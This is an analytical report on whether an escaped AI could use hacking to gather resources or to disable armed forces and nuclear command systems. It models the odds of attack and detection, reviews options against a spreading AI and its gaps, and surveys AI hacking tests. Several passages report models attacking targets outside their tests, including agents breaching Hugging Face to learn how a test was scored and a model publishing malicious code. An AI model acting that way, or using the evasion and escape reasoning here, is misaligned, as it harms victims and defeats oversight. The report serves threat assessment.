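Stopping all launches is the hardest because NC3's designers wanted it to work even after a surprise nuclear attack. The attacker's best hope would be a common-mode failure. For example, if every route for launch orders used the same software to check them, one flaw might make crews reject every order. The mixture of old equipment makes this less likely now, but modernisation could make it more likely by replacing that mixture with shared software. The attacker would also have to stop launches by Russia, China and the other nuclear powers. Even complete success would leave all these countries with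 conventional bombs, which are enough to destroy a data centre.

An attacker needs only one route to work to cause a launch, but that route has several checks. A false order would need the right codes, and the crew would have to believe it and act on it. The attacker might steal the codes or recruit someone who knows the procedures. A launch could kill millions of people and start a war, but it would leave most of the world's armed forces intact.

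An attacker might provoke a nuclear war without breaking into a launch system. Lin's book describes satellites and networks that carry both ordinary and nuclear military messages. Suppose two nuclear powers are close to war, and a hacker breaks into one of these networks to read about troop movements. The network's owner may think its enemy is preparing to cripple its nuclear forces, and may use them while it still can. An escaped AI or a criminal gang could cause this by accident with an OC3 break-in, because it might not know what else the network is for.

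People have kept false alarms from causing nuclear disaster before. In 1983, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for American missiles, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false. A hacker would find it harder to create a false alarm in the United States because they would have to fool the satellites and the radars together. But faked messages from officials could add to the confusion, and Cortino and Murphy include AI-enabled deception among the threats that nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) must withstand.

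Hacking between rival states has rarely led to serious escalation. No government treated NotPetya as a reason to go to war, despite its enormous cost. Governments have usually had time to investigate and talk to each other. They might have only minutes if their nuclear forces seemed to be in danger. The Kremlin indicated in 2024 that a crisis hotline with the United States was not in use. Governments might also blame the wrong attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) describes a RAND exercise in which people playing senior US officials faced a global cyberattack before anyone had traced it to uncontrolled AI agents.

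An AI that tried to provoke a war would have very little influence over what happened next. A government might recognise the false alarm, or retaliate against a country where the AI had its servers. The war could destroy the power stations and chip factories that the AI depended on, and kill the people who maintained them. It could also leave some governments and armies intact, and they would have strong reason to hunt the AI if they discovered what it had done. An AI that wanted to keep running would therefore be taking an enormous risk. One that did not care about its own survival, or did not understand what it had broken into, might be more dangerous.

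### RAND's options against an AI that has spread

Armed forces with working weapons still need to know where to aim them. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways the United States might be able to respond, quickly and alone, to an AI that is spreading around the world and threatens the US government or humanity.

The most drastic is to explode nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. At full strength, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long, which might destroy small components attached to it. But each explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer gives a rough calculation for a worldwide attack:

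- Earth's land area: about 150 million km²
- Area to cover, if a tenth is enough: 15 million km²
- Explosions needed: 15 million ÷ 100,000 = 150

The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover. A windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. The attack might therefore wreck the power grid but leave many of the AI's chips undamaged. Other nuclear powers would probably think they were under attack and fire back. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using this option would be met.

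Another option is to shut down the internet, so that the AI would find it harder to copy itself and its copies would find it harder to coordinate. There are several ways to attempt this:

- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that internet traffic uses. This might make nearly all of the internet unreachable, but many of these companies are outside the United States.
- The organisations that run the *domain name system*, which turns website names into numerical addresses, could switch off its 13 main servers. Nine of the 12 organisations are based in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
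- Workers could disconnect undersea cables and the buildings where networks join. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest of these buildings and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the AI could still use satellites and private networks.

A shutdown would also disrupt banks, emergency services and the hunt for the AI. None of these methods would delete any of the AI's copies, so people would still have to find and remove them without the internet.

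The remaining option is to fight the AI with other AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would spread between computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer AI" would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. The hunter could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue might have to steal computing power. But the hunter might lose if it were tightly controlled, and might go rogue too if it weren't. Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than the other options, although they are still highly speculative.

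He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide. If he is right, such an AI might not have to disable any army to survive, because bombing a few buildings would not destroy it.

Surviving is still much easier than taking control. Vermeer also assumes that the AI can keep running without human maintainers and already has a great deal of power over physical systems. An AI hiding on rented servers would have neither advantage, and governments could use local measures that he deliberately leaves out, such as cutting the power to one data centre at a time. He recommends that governments agree before a crisis on how to coordinate such responses to an AI with copies in many countries.

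## How much failure and detection each use can tolerate

An AI trying to disable every armed force that could bomb its hardware would have to succeed against every target, whereas a thief has to succeed only occasionally. The simple probability models below show how large this difference is. Their success rates are invented, but real cases give some idea of whether they are reasonable.

### Theft and a decisive strike compared

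Suppose an AI tries to rob 100 companies and has a 10% chance of success each time. The simplest model treats the attempts as *independent*, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of the others.

- Chance that one attempt fails: 1 − 0.10 = 0.90
- Chance that all 100 fail: 0.90¹⁰⁰ = about 0.00003
- Chance of at least one success: 1 − 0.00003 = 99.997%

About ten of the attempts would succeed on average. Even if each attempt had only a 2.3% chance of success, the AI would have a 90% chance of robbing at least one company. It could make up for poor hacking by making more attempts.

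Now suppose the AI has to disable 20 air bases, any one of which could send aircraft to bomb its data centre.

- Chance of disabling all 20 with 95% success at each: 0.95²⁰ = 36%
- Success needed at each base for a 90% chance of disabling all 20: 0.90 to the power 1/20 = 99.5%
- Success needed at each base if there are 50: 0.90 to the power 1/50 = 99.8%

An attacker that succeeded 19 times out of 20 would probably still lose, even though that rate would be very good by the standards of known sabotage. In the Polish attack of December 2025, for example, security software and changed passwords stopped some of the hackers' attempts.

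Partial success is also worth much less to an attacker trying to disable human opposition than to one gathering resources. A thief who tries to rob 100 companies and succeeds at three keeps the money from all three, but an attacker that disables 19 of 20 bases has alerted the crews at the last one, who can still fight back.

### Relaxing the assumptions

In practice, targets share equipment, defenders learn, and an attacker may get a second chance. The table shows how each of these changes the skill needed to strike the 20 bases.

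| Assumption | Success needed per attempt for a 90% chance overall |
|---|---|
| 20 independent bases, all essential | 99.5% |
| Each base has a backup that must also fail | 99.7% |
| Disabling any 16 of the 20 is enough | 87% |
| 15 of the 20 depend on one shared component | 98.3% |
| One retry at each base, as likely to work as the first try | 92.8% |
| One retry at each base, half as likely to work | 99.0% |

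Redundancy can help either side. Backups would give the attacker 40 targets instead of 20, but an attacker that can miss four bases and still succeed needs far less skill. An AI running in one building has to disable every base within range of it. An AI with copies in many countries could survive a few air raids, so the computing power it had gathered earlier would reduce the skill it needed for a strike.

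Common-mode failure also lowers the skill required, because one success can disable many targets. If 15 of the 20 bases rely on the same software, the attacker has to succeed six times instead of 20, and a 95% chance of success each time gives it a 74% chance of disabling all 20.

The best measured example of such a failure was an accident on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Despite this small share, the disruption was widespread because many large organisations used CrowdStrike. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the outage halted airline services, disrupted healthcare organisations and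 government agencies, and was still causing problems the following week.

The repair was simple but slow. Staff had to apply it by hand on each computer unless they could automate it (TechRadar, *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*). Even so, airlines had largely recovered by the next day, after cancelling thousands of flights (TechCentral.ie, *Microsoft says less than 1% of its systems affected by CrowdStrike failure*, 2024).

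The outage shows that one bad update can stop many important organisations at once. It is weaker evidence about a deliberate attack. A hacker would first have had to take over CrowdStrike's update system, which might need an OC4 or OC5 operation. The hacker could then have erased the affected computers and made recovery much slower, but over 99% of Windows machines would still have been untouched.

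Shared defences make things harder for the thief. Suppose the AI uses the same trick on all 100 companies, with a 50% chance that a common defence blocks it everywhere and otherwise a 20% chance of working at each company. The average success rate is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success falls from 99.997% to about 50%. A thief therefore benefits from varying its methods, while a decisive attacker benefits from one method that works everywhere.

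Defenders who learn raise the skill needed for both uses. If the remaining companies learned enough from each attempted theft to cut the next attempt's chance of success by a tenth, from 10% to 9% to 8.1% and so on, 100 attempts would have only a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Most of the later attempts would add almost nothing to that chance.

Defenders are often slow to fix known flaws. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already using. Attackers began using newly published flaws after five days on average. A thief could keep stealing from the slower companies for weeks after the faster ones had protected themselves.

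A decisive attacker could strike everywhere at once to give defenders no time to learn, but it would then lose most of the benefit of retries. A second try at each base would help a lot if the defenders had learned nothing from the first, but very little if the first had halved the second's chance of success. The second try would also have to come before the base launched its aircraft.

### Disposable and burned access

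An attempt can fail without anyone noticing, and a successful one can reveal the attacker, so detection needs its own model.

*Disposable access* is access that an attacker can lose and replace without much harm to its plan. An AI could run on dozens or hundreds of stolen cloud accounts and accept that their owners will close some of them. If it stole five accounts a day and each lasted ten days, it would have about 50 at any time. If owners closed them twice as fast, it would have about 25 and less computing power, but losing any one account would not stop it.

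An attacker planning a simultaneous strike has to keep every foothold until the chosen day. Suppose it needs six months to prepare, and defenders have a 1% chance of finding each of its 20 footholds in any month.

- Months of exposure: 20 footholds × 6 months = 120
- Chance that defenders find none of them: 0.99¹²⁰ = 30%
- Monthly risk per foothold needed for a 90% chance: about 0.09%

Finding one foothold might not expose the others. The operators of one base might remove the malware and tell nobody, or treat it as ordinary spying. But if the footholds shared code or servers, one discovery could lead investigators to the rest.

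Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model the choice between using access now and saving it. They call the chance that it survives a year of being used its *Stealth* (S), and the chance that it survives a year unused its *Persistence* (P). The attacker knows what is at stake this year but not in future years, so it sets a threshold and waits for a year in which the stakes are at least that high. The value of the access (V) is then:

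V = pG ÷ [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w reduces the value of later gains. In one example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6, P is 0.8 and w is 0.9.

- If using the access adds no risk (S = 0.8), the attacker should use it every year: V = 3.5 ÷ 0.28 = 12.5.
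- If using it nearly always reveals it (S = 0.1), the attacker should wait for stakes of 3 or more: V = 3 ÷ 0.70 = 4.3.

Axelrod and Iliev conclude that criminals whose stakes stay the same should use their access as soon as they can and for as long as they can. An attacker that cares mainly about rare, very important events should wait. A decisive attacker is an extreme case of the second kind, since nearly all the value of its access depends on one day.

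Waiting is safe only if Persistence is high. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that other people independently found only about 3% to 5% of several hundred browser vulnerabilities within three years. At a rate of 4%, an attacker relying on 20 such flaws would have a 44% chance of keeping all of them secret for three years. That chance is probably lower now, because defenders can use AI to look for flaws. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code.

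An attacker would struggle to know its own Stealth or Persistence in advance. In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin offer a rival model that they say has fewer hard-to-measure quantities.

Sabotage can go undetected at first. According to Axelrod and Iliev, Stuxnet stayed hidden for 17 months because it damaged Iran's centrifuges in short bursts while the control panel showed normal speeds. But it disabled only about a fifth of the centrifuges and probably delayed Iran by about six months. An Iranian attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. An attacker could perhaps wear down an air force's equipment secretly, but people would notice if it grounded the whole air force.

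### Bangladesh Bank and TRITON

The theft from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, shows how a hacking operation can mostly fail and still make money. TBS Graduates' *Bangladesh Bank reserve heist* traces the break-in to August 2015, about six months before the theft. In January 2016, the hackers' malware recorded officials' login details for SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to order international payments. On 4 February, just before the weekend in Bangladesh, the hackers sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 requests to transfer $951 million in total.

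The hackers who targeted Bangladesh Bank got $81 million, or 8.5% of what they had requested. Most of the other transfers failed because of a coincidence. The receiving bank's branch was in Jupiter Street, and a US congresswoman quoted in the Dhaka Tribune said the New York Fed held up the transactions because of an address. *The Lazarus heist* reports that staff in Bangladesh first noticed a malfunctioning printer, which seemed like an ordinary computer problem.

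The thieves carried on after the theft became known around the world. The US Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* alleges that the same group used similar methods to get into several other banks between 2015 and 2018, and tried to steal at least $1 billion in total. Krebs on Security (2021) reports later charges that put the thefts at roughly $200 million and the attempted thefts at more than $1.2 billion. By those figures, the hackers got about 14% to 17% of the money they tried to steal, depending on whether the attempted thefts include the successful ones.

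These percentages are shares of money, and they leave out break-ins that ended before the hackers could request a transfer. Although they make the theft model's 10% look reasonable, the share of attempts that paid anything could be much lower.

TRITON's makers had no such partial success. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute and his accomplices hacked a foreign refinery between May and September 2017 and installed TRITON on its safety system, which stops the plant when conditions become dangerous. The malware was designed to stop the safety system from working while everything looked normal, so that the hackers could damage the refinery or injure people nearby.

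Instead, the malware caused a fault that led to two automatic emergency shutdowns. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) explains that the safety system shut down the process in August when the new code failed a check, and that the company's investigation uncovered the malware. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* concludes that the hackers did not intend the shutdown. The refinery stopped temporarily, but the hackers lost their chance to cause the much greater damage they had prepared for.

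They also lost the secrecy of their method. In December 2017, a Canadian government alert, now on the website of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, named the malware and the make of controller it attacked. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems?* says that more than 15,000 sites used this safety system, although the malware allegedly targeted only one. A mistake at one refinery therefore led to a warning for thousands of other possible targets. In 2018, the hackers allegedly tried and failed to break into an American company that owned similar refineries, but the charges do not establish that the exposure caused this failure.

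The two operations were more alike before the hackers acted. If someone at Bangladesh Bank had found the malware in January, the thieves would probably have got nothing from six months of work. A single huge theft can therefore need nearly as much secrecy as sabotage. An AI could avoid needing that much secrecy by attempting many smaller thefts, but an attacker that has to disable an entire air force cannot settle for a smaller target.

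### When investigators realise that the thief is an AI

An AI that is gathering resources can survive losing an account, but its effort could fail entirely if investigators realised that it was acting on its own. Governments and companies might then start hunting for it everywhere. Cloud companies could check every customer that rented many GPUs, and exchanges could block coins from any wallet linked to the AI.

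Suppose each failed theft has a 1% chance of revealing this. If the AI makes 100 attempts and 90 fail, it has a 40% chance of going unrecognised (0.99⁹⁰), which is almost as bad as the 36% in the strike model.

But a thief can stop when it has enough. Each attempt has a 10% chance of getting the AI the money and about a 0.9% chance of failing and exposing it, so if the AI needs only one successful theft, it has about a 92% chance (10 ÷ 10.9) of getting the money before a failed attempt exposes it. The true figure would be lower, because investigators usually look hardest at the thefts that succeed. The AI might also have to keep stealing every year to pay for its servers.

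To conclude that an AI was acting on its own, investigators would need evidence that no human was directing it, since human criminals use AI too. They might seize a server, for example, where a model was planning thefts and spending all the proceeds on its own computing costs. An AI that sold its stolen coins to the usual brokers might look like any other gang. Investigators might make the connection quickly if a company had reported that one of its models had escaped, but there would be no such report for an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

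Even then, governments might not respond on a large scale. They might treat a theft of $5 million as an ordinary crime and blame whoever first set up the AI. Stricter checks would inconvenience many lawful cloud customers, and some countries might refuse to impose them. A large-scale response seems more likely if the AI stole billions, copied itself after people tried to shut it down, or broke into a power company or a military network. Nobody has tested how governments would react, so these are guesses.

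The timing of discovery would also matter a great deal. An AI with only two copies on rented servers might not survive the search that followed, while one with hundreds of copies in several countries might lose most of them and continue. Discovery would do more harm to an AI still preparing a decisive strike, even if it survived, because armies and power companies would know what to look for and could disconnect their systems before it was ready.

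## AI hacking skill in tests and incidents

The best AI systems now break into simulated company networks often enough for theft, since a thief that succeeds one time in ten can still collect plenty of money. A few have broken into real organisations. There is much less evidence that they can stay hidden in a defended network for months or damage physical equipment. Disabling military forces would also require far more reliability than theft. To reliably disable all 20 air bases in a group, for example, an attacker would have to succeed at each one more than 99% of the time.

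### Simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed tests. The simplest are *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which an AI must exploit a weakness in a system to reach hidden data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model could solve any of them before April 2025.

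Real attacks take dozens of steps on many computers, so AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that the AI has to attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with weak defences. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

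Even the April result would be good enough for a thief with many possible victims. An attacker who succeeds 30% of the time would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes another range, Cooling Tower, as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial ones. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The plant is simulated, so this does not show that the attack would get past a real plant's mechanical safeguards.

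AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, is much better protected. It imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its office, management and research systems in separate parts of the network. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators and software that watches each machine for attacks, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI spent five months building the range and did not deliberately leave a way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises British organisations on computer security, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's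 hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Two OpenAI models then solved Zero Energy in every run they completed, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The models had to obtain the *hash* (a scrambled form) of an administrator's password for the research systems. On Windows, an attacker can often use the hash to log in without knowing the password. AISI gave the models this goal but no instructions for reaching it. They formed and tested theories about how the protected services worked, and they built their own tools. A typical successful run cost $168 and took about 15 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 43 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Both costs are well within the $1,000 budget of an OC1 operation, the lowest level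 on RAND's scale, although few attackers at that level could do this work.

The table shows what made each range easier than a real network.

| Range | Where the AI started | Best result above | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Inside the network | 6 of 10 | Active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alerts |
| Cooling Tower | Inside the network | 3 of 10 | The same, plus real industrial equipment |
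| Zero Energy | On a connected machine, without passwords | 12 of 12 | A security team, cloud services, employees and industrial equipment |

Zero Energy also had a setup mistake. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that the mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than it had intended. The 100% success rate therefore applies to an attacker that already has some internal access. The software also lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because the feature did not work well in the simulation.

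These gaps matter less for theft, because a thief can choose a badly defended victim. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it is possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British companies without human help. But he says the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, which an army is more likely to have than a small company.

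The results also don't establish the reliability a decisive strike would need. An attacker that succeeded only 78% of the time would still succeed in all 12 attempts about one time in 20. At that rate, it would have less than a 1% chance of disabling all 20 air bases in a set of 20 independent ones. GPT-6.2 Astra also attacked the same network 12 times, whereas air bases would differ from one another.

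### Doubling times and forecasts

AISI measures progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human expert time, that an AI can complete with a given chance of success. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' hacking horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is removed from the data. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures software engineering skill in a similar way, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

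Mythos Preview and another 2026 model, GPT-5.5, then did much better than either AISI trend predicted. How much better is unclear, because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task so that it can compare models over time. This makes the horizons shorter than they would be for an attacker who let the model process more text.

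Forecasts of when highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs) might arrive depend on these rates. If horizons doubled every 7 months for software tasks and every 8 months for hacking, HACCAs might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. But progress that takes three years if horizons double every 8 months takes about 21 months if they double every 4.7 months. Counting from the start of 2026, the faster rate would move the forecast to 2027 or 2028.

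That calculation assumes that longer tasks are the main obstacle. A HACCA would also have to run its own servers, coordinate its copies and avoid detection for weeks or months. AISI's short hacking tasks don't measure any of these abilities, and in AISI's 2025 replication tests, models struggled to keep their access to new machines. The date predicted from hacking tasks could therefore be too early, even if AI keeps getting better at them.

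Models skilled at hacking are also likely to spread. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. An AI could then use one of these models to help it without stealing one from a company.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an *exploit*, the code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits. Epoch combined about 15 sets of tests and found the model roughly 7 months ahead of the previous trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months).

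The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so some of the increase may have come from more searching. In curl, a widely used program that people and other AI tools had already checked carefully, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real.

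GPT-6 Astra later did better than earlier models on real software. The security company Irregular tests models on current products without planting flaws in them. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra, and on medium ones from 15% to 30%. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra also found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems by itself.

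New flaws in popular software could help an attacker reach many targets at once. But most browser exploits work only if somebody opens a malicious web page, whereas the elite exploits that Halstead and Righetti describe need no action from the victim. An attacker would also struggle to use a browser flaw against a radar or a power station's controllers.

### What OpenAI means by High and Critical

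OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability to decide what safeguards they need. Its Preparedness Framework rates a model High if the model removes obstacles to hacking on a larger scale. A model could do this by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities.

The bar for Critical is higher. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model can reach it in either of two ways:

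- by finding zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turning them into working exploits, with no human help
- by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

The High definition fits resource-gathering well, because an AI that can automatically rob many ordinary companies has a good source of income even if the best-protected ones can keep it out. The Critical definition covers break-ins that might be needed either for gathering resources or for disabling human opposition, such as stealing a closely guarded model or getting into a power company. But neither definition describes decisive hacking, because a model can meet both and still be unable to stop one army from fighting back.

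OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model it rated Critical. That rating implies that Astra can carry out at least some difficult break-ins without expert direction. AISI's later tests support this. According to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), researchers said the Zero Energy results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models.

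A model could earn this rating by breaking into hardened company networks, without attacking a power station or a military base. It would not have to keep its access for months or damage equipment. The rating therefore does not imply that Astra can attack a country's power grid and armed forces together.

OpenAI has added safeguards meant to stop people from using these abilities. In its own tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals make Astra less useful to human criminals, but they would not necessarily stop an AI from hacking for its own purposes. AISI's results without safeguards are therefore a better guide to what such an AI could do.

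A September test gives some evidence about what Astra does without being asked. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI found an early version of Astra completing *supply-chain attacks* on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In such an attack, an attacker tampers with software that other organisations trust and install, as NotPetya's makers did with a Ukrainian accounting program. The test was simulated, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's hacking filters.

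The attacks are partly evidence of skill, since Astra had to make them work. They are also evidence that a model given a limited hacking job may attack other targets to complete it. They do not show that taking control is one of Astra's goals, because they might have been the easiest way to finish its task.

### Attacks on real organisations

Some AI systems have attacked real organisations because people told them to, while others did so during tests meant to have different targets. The table compares four cases.

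| Incident | Cause | Scale | Human direction | Use it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | State spying | About 30 organisations targeted | People chose targets and approved the removal of data | Resource-gathering |
| Anthropic's evaluations, from April 2026 | Models attacked real systems during hacking tests | Three organisations breached | People set the tests but did not choose these victims | Resource-gathering |
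| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents tried to learn how a test was scored | About 700 agents took part | People set the test but did not order this attack | Resource-gathering |
| UK benefits department, November 2026 | Unknown | Some online services down for days | Unknown | Unclear, but the result was disruption |

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a hacking group that it believes the Chinese government sponsored. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (2026) describes how the group tricked Anthropic's Claude into helping by claiming to work for a legitimate security company. Anthropic said the group automated 80% to 90% of its hacking campaign. Some researchers doubt that the campaign was so autonomous or successful, and outsiders cannot easily check because most of the details come from Anthropic.

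Even if the figure is right, people did some of the most important work by deciding whom to attack and what to take. An AI working alone would have to make those decisions itself. The Chinese government would also have protected these people from arrest. The case is therefore better evidence that AI can reduce the labour needed for spying than that it can replace a state's hackers.

OpenAI's agents acted with less direction when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. They were taking a hacking test at the time. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

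The aim of this attack was very different from that of a takeover attempt, but the number of agents matters. Many copies could work together on one target, which might make up for limited skill. The agents' messages also gave investigators a great deal of evidence, so an AI that wanted to stay hidden would have to coordinate its copies while leaving fewer traces.

Three of Anthropic's models also attacked real organisations during hacking tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of them, Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems. This resembles the start of a resource-gathering campaign, because attackers can use such code to gain access to other people's machines, but 15 systems is far fewer than a large botnet controls.

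The most disruptive of the four cases began in late November 2026, when hackers attacked the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the hackers had used AI tools. ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) notes that nobody has said publicly whether an AI ran the intrusion or only helped human hackers.

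The AI-enabled cyber-attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) shows how misleading a list of offline services can be. The department took the services down itself as a precaution, kept its phone lines open and continued to pay people. AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) reports that the website for universal credit, a benefit millions of people use, came back after six days, while some other services stayed offline. The outage was a serious inconvenience, but it did not stop the government from working.

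Other recent attacks suggest AI is making familiar methods cheaper. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. But it says the attackers used known weaknesses and the tools gave them no abilities ordinary hackers lacked. The main changes were in speed, persistence and cost, which are very useful for stealing from many victims but less useful for reaching an isolated military network.

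The NCSC also expects a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure to use AI-powered malware by 2028. Such an attack could cut off an important service, but the criminals would usually want the victim to recover and pay.

### What tests and incidents can each show

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable, because a larger budget, better supporting software or help from a human expert might have improved the scores, and AISI tested models from only one company.

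But the results may still be close to the best the same models could do against real defenders. The attack usually took 15 hours, during which a security team could have noticed it and cut the models off. Haigh thinks such attacks would be detectable, although detection would help only if somebody responded in time. A test without defenders can therefore understate a model's hacking skill and still overstate how often it would succeed.

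Real incidents include some of what the tests leave out, such as old equipment, careless employees and security staff. They also show that AI agents can reach organisations outside a laboratory. But researchers cannot calculate a success rate from these incidents, because they don't know how many attacks failed or went unnoticed. The victims were not trying to find and destroy the AI's hardware, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether an AI could survive a determined search.

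The attackers in the four incidents stole information, gained access or interrupted services, but none of the incidents had a strategic effect, such as leaving a government unable to act. The incidents don't rule out greater ability, because an AI that could do much more might have had no reason to try. They are direct evidence that existing AI can do some of the work of gathering resources.

### Placing AI on RAND's scale

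AI's hacking skill varies too much between the parts of an attack for a single RAND level to describe it. The levels below are rough estimates, based on public evidence, of what AI can do without human direction, and they are not upper limits.

| Task | Estimated level | Main evidence | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking in and stealing data | OC3, with some skills nearer OC4 | Zero Energy and exploits for new flaws | Success against an alert security team |
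| Holding access | OC2 | Attacks lasting hours or days | Months of hidden access to many networks |
| Causing physical damage | About OC2 for disruption, and none for destruction | Cooling Tower | Real equipment and mechanical safeguards |

The evidence of AI hacking skill is strongest for breaking in. Zero Energy required original research to get into a well-protected network, and the models solved it within days for a few hundred dollars. But AISI did not publish how long a human team would take, so comparing the models' skill to OC3 is a matter of judgement. Finding zero-days in popular software looks more like OC4 work. However, Astra failed on Irregular's hardest challenges, which suggests that it cannot do everything a state's best hackers can.

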